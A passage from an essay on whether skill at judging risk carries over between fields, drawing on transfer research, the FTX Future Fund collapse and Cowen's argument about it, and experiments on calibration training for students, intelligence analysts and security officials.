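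The experts improved at the marble problems without feedback. In an earlier draft, Green and colleagues report that the experts' average error fell from 16 points on the first two problems to 11 on the next two, and that they improved faster than online workers who had started with similar accuracy. They thought the experts were learning to apply what they knew, whereas the later draft suggests that the experts had found a new rule of thumb. If the first interpretation is right, people can carry over an ability to learn quickly even when they start badly. A catastrophe researcher who becomes a director might then be good at budgets by the third year, but that would not help with a decision about the donor in the first year.

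Hambrick and colleagues also give the one-ability view some support. They find the evidence from games and music too thin to settle whether intelligence still matters among people who are already skilled. The evidence from ordinary jobs is much stronger, and it shows that cognitive ability predicts performance even after long experience, though knowledge of the job usually matters more. Among 155 students who played poker, knowledge of the game explained about 36% of the differences in skill, and working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it) explained about another 7%. A very intelligent person who knows nothing about running a charity may therefore do worse at it than a moderately intelligent person who knows a lot.

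### Near and far transfer

Psychologists have been finding weak transfer of skill between tasks for more than a century. *The influence of improvement in one mental function upon the efficiency of other functions* (Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, 1901) reports that practice at estimating the areas of paper rectangles helped people much less when the shapes or sizes changed. Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation became the theory of identical elements, which holds that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two have parts in common. The theory weakened the case for the belief, held by many teachers at the time, that Latin and geometry trained the mind in general.

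Later experiments showed that people often know a useful idea but don't think to use it. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, used a puzzle about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one person in ten finds it unaided. Some participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About three in ten of them then solved the tumour problem. About three-quarters solved it after being told that the story might help, a hint that a director dealing with a charming new donor would not get.

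In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci thought that researchers kept disagreeing about far transfer partly because they meant different things by "far". They proposed describing any transfer by what a person carries over and how much the context changes. Their scheme divides context into six dimensions, which the table applies to a researcher who turns from estimating extinction risks to deciding whether to rely on a donor.

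| Dimension of context | Estimating extinction risk | Judging the donor | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Viruses, weapons, AI systems | Accounts, contracts, the donor's business | Far |
| Physical setting | An office and seminar rooms | Mostly the same office | Near |
| Time | Habits learned over many years | The same week, or years after leaving research | Near or far |
| Function | Finding out what is true | Keeping the organization alive | Far |
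| Social setting | Alone, or with colleagues who expect criticism | With staff whose salaries depend on the grant | Fairly far |
| Modality | Reading, writing and numbers | Conversations, documents and a decision to act | Fairly far |

The distance is large on most of these dimensions, and the only clearly near one, the office, is probably the least important. What the researcher carries over looks more promising. Barnett and Ceci distinguish specific procedures from general principles, and "start from the base rate" is a principle that makes sense for donors as well as for pandemics. They also ask what kind of improvement to look for, and the researcher might well approach the donor decision more systematically than other people without deciding it any better.

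Their last question is how much a person has to remember unprompted. Participants in an experiment often only have to carry out a method they've been told to use. Someone filling in a forecasting survey is given the question but has to choose a method. The director has to realize that there is a question, recall a suitable method and use it, all without a prompt. This is the hardest of the three, and it's where most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed.

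Defenders of the one-ability view can accept these findings but object that they mostly concern narrow techniques, like estimating the area of a rectangle or predicting the odds on a horse. Few of these studies measured broad habits of reasoning, such as checking base rates or looking for evidence against one's own opinion. A handicapper's inability to pick stocks doesn't show that someone who always asks how often pandemics happen will forget to ask how often donors go bankrupt. This objection is fair, but it only shows that the question is open.

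In *How Experts Solve a Novel Problem in Experimental Design* (1993), Jan Maarten Schraagen asked people with different amounts of research experience to design an experiment in a field that was new to them. The experienced researchers still divided the problem into parts and worked through them in a sensible order, but their designs were considerably worse than those of experts who knew the field. Schraagen concluded that the form of their reasoning carried over to the new field, but that its content was worse.

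A catastrophe researcher judging whether a donor will keep paying probably has a similar problem. The researcher may remember to look for a base rate but choose the wrong one, such as how often long-established foundations stop paying, when the donor is the founder of a three-year-old company. Someone who knows the industry would choose better, even if they had never heard the term "base rate".

### Epistemic trespassing

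In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts trespassers when they pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. One example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel-winning chemist who made strong medical claims for large doses of vitamin C. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, the skill to interpret it, or both. Intelligent and careful people also trespass, partly because many important questions belong to several fields and nobody is an expert in all of them.

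The donor decision is a question of this sort. It involves accounting, law, the donor's industry and the charity's own plans, so almost anyone who answers it alone is making judgments outside their expertise. Extinction forecasts also span several fields and may call for biology, engineering and political science. A researcher who has spent years answering such questions may have stopped noticing when they go beyond their own field.

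Ballantyne thinks that experts who realize they are trespassing can keep a confident opinion if they have a good defence, and he considers three. First, the other field may have no relevant evidence or skill that the trespasser lacks, as a physicist might say of astrology. Second, the trespasser's own field may have evidence strong enough to settle the question by itself. Third, the trespasser's skills may transfer. Each defence can be true, but a trespasser is badly placed to tell, since it's hard to know what a field contains without having learned it. Ballantyne also cites the psychological research on weak transfer as a reason to doubt the third defence. In his view, trespassers without a good defence should be less confident, work with people who know the other field, or learn it properly.

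The first defence fails for the donor decision because fraud investigators and insolvency lawyers know things that catastrophe researchers don't. The second fails because studying pandemics can't show whether a particular company's accounts are honest. The only defence left is that skill carries over from one field to another, so a catastrophe researcher who is confident about a donor has to assume the point in dispute.

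Ballantyne's advice suits commentators better than directors, because a commentator can decline to have an opinion, while a director has to accept or refuse the grant. For a director, modesty mostly means getting help from someone who knows more about donors, which requires knowing when to ask. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers usually resist judging matters outside their competence, and connect this with clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Catastrophe forecasters get neither from their forecasts, so they have fewer chances to learn where their competence ends.

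## The FTX collapse and what it says about catastrophe forecasters

In 2022 some of the best-known people working on catastrophic risk faced a real version of the donor decision and got it badly wrong. The donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who said he made money to give it away. Since his companies collapsed, people have argued over whether that mistake is a reason to distrust what the people he funded say about much larger dangers.

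### The Future Fund and its donor

The FTX Future Fund was the part of Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation that aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*, it opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran it, and Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and the best-known figure in effective altruism, was an unpaid adviser. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported in March 2023 that the fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in less than nine months, including about $33 million to organizations connected with MacAskill.

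The fund's money came from Bankman-Fried's businesses, so the fund could last only as long as they did. The rest of the movement depended on him too. In 2022, when FTX was about three years old, he appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, and the host introduced him as the biggest single source of money committed to the movement's projects.

The collapse took little more than a week. Early in November 2022, a leaked balance sheet showed that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held a large amount of FTT, a token that FTX had issued. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that the company would sell its FTT. The price fell, and customers withdrew about $5 billion before FTX halted withdrawals. FTX could not repay the rest because Alameda had been using customers' deposits, and more than $8 billion was missing.

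Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dates the Future Fund team's resignation to Thursday 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded them. They also warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Organizations that had counted on the fund for a year's income had to look for other funding.

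A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* reports that he has since asked the US Supreme Court to review the case.

### What people could have known

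Bankman-Fried had started Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main charity. Donors from the movement provided the first funding, and most of the early staff belonged to it. TIME reports that within months his colleagues thought he was hiding dangerous shortcuts from them. A former engineer, Naia Bouscal, told the magazine that the firm didn't know how much money it had. In April 2018 four executives asked him to resign. They had prepared a document accusing him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers. He refused, and they left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

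Four people with knowledge of the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the large funder Open Philanthropy, about Bankman-Fried's honesty and business ethics. Other sources said that leaders played down the warnings or treated them as an ordinary quarrel at a young company. Semafor, in which Bankman-Fried had invested, had already reported in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) that the Centre's trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. He stayed on the board of the Centre's US arm until 2019. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation then under way. TIME adds that nobody had accused the movement's leaders of a crime.

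These warnings were about character and controls rather than theft, and none of the people who gave them claimed to have foreseen a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, so even a thorough investigation in 2018 could not have found it.

A former employee who quit in early 2018 gives a more mixed account in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. The employee describes Bankman-Fried as a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings. But he let the employee tell recruits not to join, and he honored an informal promise of equity, though no signed contract required him to. The employee concedes that Alameda's bad accounting made bad accounting at FTX predictable, but was still shocked by its extent, because FTX had audited accounts and had passed the checks of major investors. A reader pointed out that the auditors had not examined FTX's internal controls,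 and that the law did not require this for a private company.

The table separates what people could have learned by asking from what only an investigator could have found.

| Fact | Who could have learned it before the collapse |
|---|---|
| The movement relied heavily on one donor, whose wealth came from a young company in a volatile industry | Anyone |
| Half of Alameda's staff had left in 2018 after a dispute over its management | Anyone who asked around in the movement |
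| Alameda's early accounts were in disorder, and former colleagues thought its founder dishonest | The leaders who heard the warnings, and anyone who questioned former staff |
| FTX's auditors had not examined its internal controls | An investor or large grantee that asked what the audit covered |
| Alameda was spending FTX customers' money | A few insiders, or an investigator with access to both firms' records |

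The first of these facts was enough to justify precautions, although only the last is fraud. A cryptocurrency exchange can fail without anybody stealing from it. Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, had gone bankrupt in 2014. A charity that kept a year's reserves and didn't spend promised money before it arrived would have been fairly safe whether FTX failed through fraud or bad luck.

At least one person in the movement did something like this. In a comment under the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, someone whose organization had taken a Future Fund grant recalled that almost all the movement's leaders they had talked to about Bankman-Fried said to assume he lied much more than most people. The organization took the grant anyway, but the commenter steered it towards a different lender for a property purchase, because a long relationship with FTX seemed more dangerous than a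 grant. What people knew evidently depended a good deal on whom they asked, since another commenter who had asked leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2021 learned little more than that early Alameda had been "a hard breakup".

### Cowen's argument

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a conclusion about catastrophe forecasting within days of the collapse. Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk*, a post on the blog that Cowen helps to write, is only five sentences long and leaves one premise unstated. With that premise added as the fourth step, the argument runs as follows:

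1. Hardly anyone associated with the Future Fund foresaw the threat to the fund's existence.
2. They were as close to that threat as anyone could be.
3. The systems that might cause a global catastrophe are far more complex and far more distant.
4. Foreseeing a threat to one's own organization takes some of the same skill as foreseeing a threat to humanity.
5. The fund's people therefore deserve less trust when they predict threats to humanity.

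The first step seems broadly right, although some people had worried about Bankman-Fried. The second is only partly right. Being close gave the team access to former Alameda staff and to Bankman-Fried himself, but the team also owed him their jobs, and MacAskill was an old friend of his. An outsider without those ties might have found it easier to be suspicious. The third step is right about complexity, but a dishonest company is hard to study in a way that a virus is not, because the company can falsify its accounts.

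Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step, which Cowen supported by writing that many of the real sources of existential risk come down to hubris and human frailty. If catastrophes usually start with overconfident people whom nobody checks, FTX was a small example of what catastrophe forecasters are supposed to understand. FTX is much less relevant if catastrophes are more likely to start with an unfamiliar property of a virus or a computer program.

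Cowen concluded that he would generally rather invest in talent and good institutions than try to fine-tune predictions about existential risk. Good institutions would have helped here, since an independent board at FTX might have stopped the transfers to Alameda, and a rule against relying on one donor would have limited the damage to charities.

Betting on talent would have helped less, since Bankman-Fried seemed to have so much. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded ten months before the collapse, Cowen held him up as the kind of person the movement lacked, someone who could make a project happen. The Future Fund's staff also thought they were investing in talent. When they resigned, they wrote that they had joined to support "incredible people and projects".

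### Replies to Cowen

The writer Scott Alexander mocked this kind of reasoning in a parody of press coverage of effective altruism. In it, a gunman has wounded a climatologist who claims to predict the Earth's temperature until 2200, and the reporter asks why anyone should trust climatologists about a future catastrophe when they can't protect themselves in the present. The question is absurd because predicting shootings and predicting the climate have no skill in common, so Alexander is attacking Cowen's unstated fourth step.

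Some readers thought the shooting in the parody was too easy a case. They instead imagined a group of climatologists who build their headquarters on a flood plain, buy no insurance and lose the building to a flood. This would be more embarrassing, but most people would still trust the climate models, which other scientists have tested against long records of measurements. Nobody can test an extinction forecast that way, so it depends much more on the forecaster's general good sense. Evidence that a forecaster lacks good sense therefore matters more than it would for a climatologist.

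Another reply is that assessing a donor and studying pandemics are different subjects, which Cowen linked by using "existential risk" in two senses. Researchers use the term for threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, whereas Cowen applied it to the end of a grant-making fund. Someone deciding whether to believe a warning about a new strain of flu should look first at the forecaster's record on earlier outbreaks, and hardly at all at how well the forecaster runs an office. That's sensible advice for flu, but extinction forecasters have no such record, so people have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how those forecasters have handled other risks.

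Some defenders of the fund's staff also pointed out that the staff never made a bad forecast about FTX, because they never considered the question. That kind of oversight would matter in catastrophe research too, because researchers have to think of a danger before they can estimate how likely it is. The philosopher Toby Ord, who founded the Centre for Effective Altruism with MacAskill, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from unforeseen human-made risks at about 1 in 30.

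The defence isn't quite accurate either, because the general question of whether donors were sound had come up. Semafor reports that after US prosecutors charged another cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo, the Centre announced that it was preparing a policy of checks on all its donors. There was even a forecast about FTX itself: in early 2022, about 40 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that it would default on customers' funds that year at 1%. One such failure can't show that 1% was unreasonable given public information, but the forecast suggests that asking the question would have achieved little unless somebody had also looked for private information.

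A harder objection for Cowen is that professional investors, whose job was to judge companies, also missed the danger and valued FTX at up to $32 billion. Cowen missed it as well. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, he said that nobody understands an institution without knowing where its hidden leverage is, meaning the borrowing that magnifies its gains and losses. He then asked Bankman-Fried about hidden leverage in decentralized crypto finance, but not at FTX. If so many capable people were fooled, the fund's staff may have been no worse than average at judging companies. Semafor gives a similar argument, that the movement's leaders lacked the expertise to weigh the warning signs and that investigating was a job for journalists, regulators and the police.

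The comparison with investors leaves out how much more the movement had to lose. A venture capital firm spreads its money over many companies, expects some to fail and can lose no more than its stake in each. Effective altruism lost its largest source of promised funding and much of its reputation in the same week. On the movement's own assumptions, this also made global catastrophes slightly more likely, since the money would have paid for preventing them. Its leaders therefore had reason to investigate harder than any investor, or to hire someone who could. They were also better placed to investigate, because the people who had walked out of Alameda were their former colleagues. The comparison also omits the many people who didn't put money into FTX, although most of them probably distrusted cryptocurrency in general and hadn't detected anything wrong at FTX.

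The leaders' dependence on Bankman-Fried's money may also explain their mistake. Someone who had worked closely with MacAskill told TIME that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he hadn't been so rich. If that is right, the leaders erred mainly because they were reluctant to act on bad news about a benefactor, and better forecasting technique would not have fixed that. The same reluctance could distort a catastrophe forecast whenever the forecaster's funder hopes for a particular answer.

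### How far one failure should change an opinion

Bayes' rule makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that before the collapse an observer thought it 50% likely that a certain group forecasts catastrophes well. The observer then learns that the group missed the danger at FTX. If the danger was very hard to see, perhaps good catastrophe forecasters would miss it 90% of the time and poor ones 97%. The chance that the group forecasts well is now

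(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 48%.

The observer has hardly any reason to think less of the group. But if the danger was easier to see, so that good forecasters would miss it 50% of the time and poor ones 80%, the result is

(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 38%.

This is a real loss of trust, but it is far from showing that the group can't forecast. The observer's confidence in the group would fall to 10% only if poor forecasters were nine times as likely as good ones to miss the danger. Even if every poor forecaster missed it, eight out of nine good ones would have had to catch it, which is hard to believe when so many investors did not.

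The miss rates depend on how detectable the danger was and on how much skill the two tasks share. The table changes only the overlap between judging donors well and forecasting catastrophes well. It assumes that half of all groups are good judges of donors, and that good judges would miss the danger 50% of the time and bad ones 90%.

| Good catastrophe forecasters who judge donors well | Poor catastrophe forecasters who judge donors well | Miss rate, good forecasters | Miss rate, poor forecasters | Chance that the group forecasts well, after a miss |
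|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 66% | 74% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% | 58% | 82% | 41% |

Figures of 60% and 40% give a correlation of .2 between the two skills. Mellers, Baker and colleagues found about the same average correlation among their three laboratory measures of judgment. If skill at forecasting catastrophes and skill at judging donors are correlated about that strongly, a group's failure to see the danger at FTX should lower trust in its forecasts by only about three percentage points.

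An observer who denies that any skill carries over would put 50% in both columns, as in the first row. That observer's opinion of the group doesn't change, so Cowen's argument fails and Alexander's parody is fair. But if the two skills are unrelated, a group that excels at forecasting catastrophes is no more likely than any other to judge donors well, and its members can't offer their work on extinction as a reason to trust them with a budget or a board seat. Some may be excellent managers, but they would have to show it through their management work. A group's practical failures should count more heavily against its catastrophe research the more it relies on that research to claim practical authority.

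Observers also shouldn't draw the same conclusion about everyone who missed the danger. Leaders who had heard the warnings of 2018 had a much better chance of seeing it than a junior employee who joined the fund in 2022, so their mistake is stronger evidence about their judgment. A virologist who only received a grant had little reason to investigate FTX. Observers shouldn't count each person's mistake as a separate failure either. If a hundred people trusted Bankman-Fried because the same respected friend vouched for him, that is closer to one mistake than to a hundred. Observers can learn more from other organizations' records than from counting the people who were wrong about FTX.

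### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried may be a case in which an abstract rule about risk carried over into practice and did harm. In the January 2022 interview, Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means valuing a gamble at its average outcome. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

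Bankman-Fried first gave caveats, including that the two Earths must not interact and that nobody could really know the odds. He then defended continuing to play in the pure hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to "nonexistence", Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round of the game multiplies the average number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds the average is about 1.22 Earths, which a risk-neutral player counts as a 22% improvement. But the player has about one chance in 840 of ending up with 1,024 Earths, and otherwise ends up with none.

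Many gamblers and traders follow a more cautious rule, the Kelly criterion, which gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability 51% and loses it otherwise, the Kelly stake is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2% of the player's wealth. Bankman-Fried had argued publicly for betting more than Kelly recommends. The case for this is serious when the money is for charity, because a second million dollars may buy almost as many malaria nets as the first, even though it would add less to most people's own lives.

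His former colleagues describe behaviour that fits the rule. In the comments under the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, one who left Alameda in 2018 described his "enormous appetite for risk" and thought anyone who had heard him on a podcast could tell. Another recalled that the firm made roughly $10 million to $30 million from a gap between bitcoin prices in Japan and elsewhere, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) sets the double-or-nothing exchange beside Judge Kaplan's remark, at sentencing, that Bankman-Fried was willing to flip a coin over whether life on Earth continues.

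This doesn't show that the rule caused the crime. Many people with no opinion on risk neutrality have stolen from customers, and Kaplan also said that customers' money went to political contributions and property in the Bahamas. One former colleague suspected that Bankman-Fried cared more about power than about doing good, but warned readers to give that impression very little weight.

If the rule did guide him, it misled him partly because FTX differed from Cowen's game. The worst result in the game is zero, but another commenter under the resignation statement pointed out that an altruist's bets can turn out worse than that, as these did when customers lost their savings and the movement lost its reputation. The player also knows the true odds, while a trader has to guess them. As with Schraagen's researchers, the form of the reasoning may have carried over while its content got worse.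 Bankman-Fried could calculate a bet's average outcome, but he relied on that calculation when he didn't know the odds and the money belonged to his customers.

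## Whether training in probability carries over to new subjects

The training claim is the easiest of the three claims about transfer to test, because experimenters can teach people to judge probabilities in one subject and then test them in another. Psychologists have done this since at least 1961, mostly with calibration. They have found little evidence that a few hours of practice on trivia makes a person's confidence trustworthy on any subject, so a catastrophe researcher who has done the practice has little reason to think it safe to act on a feeling of being 80% sure about a donor. The evidence for transfer is stronger for general rules of reasoning, such as not relying on small samples.

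### How calibration training works

Trainees answer a batch of questions and state how confident they are in each answer. They may judge whether a statement is true, with a confidence between 50% and 100%, or give a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. The trainer then compares their confidence with their results. Someone who gave 20 answers with 80% confidence and got only 13 right learns that they were right 65% of the time when they felt 80% sure. Trainees then adjust their confidence and try another batch.

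Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 judgments each. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, report that these were two-choice general-knowledge questions. After each session, an experimenter discussed the trainee's results and calibration graph with them for five to ten minutes. Almost all the learning came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

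People learned quickly, so the training takes little time, but their speed also suggests that they were learning something simple, perhaps just to be less sure. Adams and Adams found limited transfer in 1961. Their training on a series of tasks improved calibration on a separate task, but by less than on the tasks people had practised, according to *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019).

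Lichtenstein soon came to doubt efforts to train people to be calibrated. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) suggest that such efforts "may be misplaced". They show that people who get no outcome feedback should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a charity has ten donors who all made their money in cryptocurrency, and correctly gives each a 10% chance of defaulting. If a single crash would ruin all ten and nothing else could ruin any of them, then either none or all will default, and the charity will look badly calibrated either way. Trivia questions don't have this problem, because the distance to Mars has no bearing on the year of Shakespeare's birth, but predictions about donors and catastrophes often do.

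### General knowledge, eyewitness memory and art

*I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) compared people's confidence about facts with their confidence about things they had seen. In the first experiment, two strangers addressed a psychology class and gave the students a general-knowledge quiz. Some days later, 117 of them answered questions about the visit, such as what colour shirt the speaker had worn. Their confidence was 16 percentage points too high on the quiz and 19 points too high on the memory questions.

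Students who were more overconfident about facts also tended to be more overconfident about what they had seen, with a correlation of .34. In a second experiment, which used a film clip, the correlation was .17. These results give some support to the correlation claim, but even at .34, overconfidence on one test accounts for only about 12% of the variation in overconfidence on the other. Bornstein and Zickafoose suggest that courts could give witnesses a quiz and be more cautious about the confidence of those who are very overconfident on it. A board could do the same with candidates for a director's job, but with correlations this low it would learn little about any one candidate.

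Much of the consistency came from habit, as people seem to have a usual level of confidence whatever they are asked. Students' average confidence on the two tests correlated at .33 in the first experiment and .49 in the second, while their accuracy correlated at only .09 and .16. Students who were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones on one test also had a weak tendency to be so on the other (.16 and .24), which habit alone can't explain.

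The second experiment also tested training. Before the 96 students answered questions about the film, some read that they had been overconfident on the earlier quiz, others read that most people are, and the rest read neither. Students who read either warning were overconfident by 6 points, compared with 17 for the others, so a warning about facts did affect judgments about memory. But the warnings made students less sure of everything, without improving how well each level of confidence matched the results or making students better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

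Stone and Opel then showed that calibration and discrimination need different kinds of training. They asked 84 students with no background in art history to look at slides of artworks and give the probability that each came from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides before training and another 100 after. One group received "performance feedback", a graph of their own calibration along with advice, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. Another received "environmental feedback", a half-hour lecture on how to recognize each period. A control group did an unrelated task. The table shows results before and after, with overconfidence in percentage points.

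| Group | Hard slides, correct | Hard slides, overconfidence | Easy slides, correct | Easy slides, overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 | 73% → 75% | 4 → −2 |
| Art history lecture | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 | 74% → 81% | 4 → 11 |
| Control | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 | 75% → 79% | 5 → 2 |

The lecture made students much better at identifying hard slides and improved their discrimination, but they overestimated how much they had learned. On the easy slides, their overconfidence nearly tripled. Feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Students who received this feedback mostly stopped using probabilities near 0% and 100% and gave ones between 30% and 70% instead.

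The subject was art throughout, so this was not a test of transfer, but it is relevant to a researcher who turns to an unfamiliar practical problem. Reading about cryptocurrency exchanges for a week would probably help the researcher tell sound ones from weak ones, but it might also make the researcher more confident than the reading justified. Stone and Opel cite an older experiment in which psychologists read more and more about a patient's life and grew surer of their answers about him without becoming much more accurate. A donor's file could have the same effect on a director, particularly if the donor had supplied most of its contents.

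### Petroleum students and recognition failure

The Australian experiment by Babadimas and colleagues comes closest to testing whether general training improves judgment in a person's own profession. The participants were 54 current and recent students of petroleum engineering. For each question, they gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the right number. They began with general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then emailed about half of them their results and advice on giving wider ranges. Everyone then took another general-knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering, which included a question about how much stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

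Before training, the trained group's ranges contained the right number 42% of the time, when they should have contained it 80% of the time. After training, the figure rose to 59% on general knowledge, but it was only about 50% on petroleum. The 29 students in the control group scored around 50% on every test.

Babadimas and colleagues call the result ambiguous because two reasonable comparisons lead to different conclusions. The trained group did no better than the control group on the petroleum questions, which suggests that nothing carried over. But the trained group did 8 points better on petroleum than it had on general knowledge before training. That is about half of its 17-point gain on general knowledge, which suggests that half the training carried over. The control group's results imply that the tests were about equally hard, so an easier petroleum test probably doesn't explain the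 8-point gain.

The trained group started slightly behind the control group and finished level with it on petroleum, which could mean that some of the training carried over. But with so few students, chance could have produced the same pattern. The groups also weren't fully comparable, because the researchers moved two students to the control group after they failed a short quiz on the training document, leaving 25 in the trained group. The experiment rules out complete transfer but can't show whether there was slight transfer or none.

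Any loss is striking, because the students took the petroleum test soon after the training and the questions had exactly the same form. Babadimas and colleagues suspect recognition failure, meaning that people don't notice that a skill learned on one problem applies to another that looks different. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed this way on the tumour puzzle. The petroleum students may have thought of wide ranges as a technique for trivia and answered questions about rocks in their usual way. The researchers propose testing this by reminding some students to use the training on the petroleum questions. If the reminder closed the gap, it would show that the students had the skill but hadn't recognised that it applied.

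Another finding may matter more to organizations that buy such training. Of the 54 students, 31 had already taken a course that taught calibration, but they were no better calibrated than the rest. They presumably understood the idea when they learned it, but that didn't help them once they stopped practising.

### Intelligence analysts and security officials

Students may not try very hard, and their mistakes have no consequences for them. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian analysts, whose work depends on stating uncertainty well. The analysts took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours, with repeated quizzes and feedback. It taught them to start with very wide ranges, and to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why. It also taught them to check whether they meant the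 confidence they stated. In this test, someone who says they are 80% confident chooses between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and spinning a wheel that gives them an 80% chance of winning the same amount. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower the 80%.

Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true/false questions comparing the populations of two cities, and gave 20 ranges for the population of a city. The course had used the same formats with varied general knowledge, so the subject was somewhat new. The course greatly reduced the analysts' overconfidence on the ranges, but on the true/false questions, where they were already underconfident, they became more so. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts more doubtful in general without making them better at judging how much they knew.

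Two further results support this. If the analysts had gained a common skill, those who improved more on one task should have tended to improve more on the other, but they didn't. They also didn't answer more true/false questions correctly after the course (80% before and 76% after), so growing knowledge can't explain the greater underconfidence. The experiment had no untrained group, which makes the size of the changes less certain, but practice alone can't easily explain opposite effects on the two tasks. The course would have looked very effective if the analysts had been tested only on ranges, and harmful if they had been tested only on true/false questions.

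The shift could harm the analysts' real work. Mandel and a colleague had earlier examined more than 2,000 Canadian intelligence forecasts and found them underconfident. An analyst who learned from trivia to be less sure might give ministers even vaguer warnings.

By contrast, national security officials appear to be overconfident, at least when they answer quickly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only about 58% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1, so they would have done better by answering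 50% every time, which scores 0.250. Statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge.

They also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were given was true. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such pairs should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110%. A board might similarly be too confident in a donor if asked how likely the donor is to be sound, and less confident if asked how likely the donor is to be unsound.

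To test a remedy, Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a briefing before the survey. The briefing, which took about two minutes to read, showed how overconfident earlier participants had been and explained that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Officials who read it scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not (lower is better). This is a real improvement for two minutes of reading, although the briefed officials still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Lower certainty accounted for 91% of the gain, which fits Kelly and Mandel's view of what such training does.

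The test also covered the same subject as the training. The briefing described mistakes on this kind of survey, and officials took the survey immediately afterwards. The result shows that people can use a warning they receive just before a task, but not that they would remember it a month later while negotiating a treaty or choosing a contractor.

### When more doubt helps and when it hurts

Friedman advises officials who think an outcome is likely to treat its chance as closer to 60% than 90%. A little arithmetic shows how much the value of this advice depends on the person. Take someone like the officials, whose 90% claims are true 57% of the time. If they say 90%, their expected Brier score on such claims is

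0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² ≈ 0.35.

If they say 60% instead, it improves to

0.57 × 0.4² + 0.43 × 0.6² ≈ 0.25.

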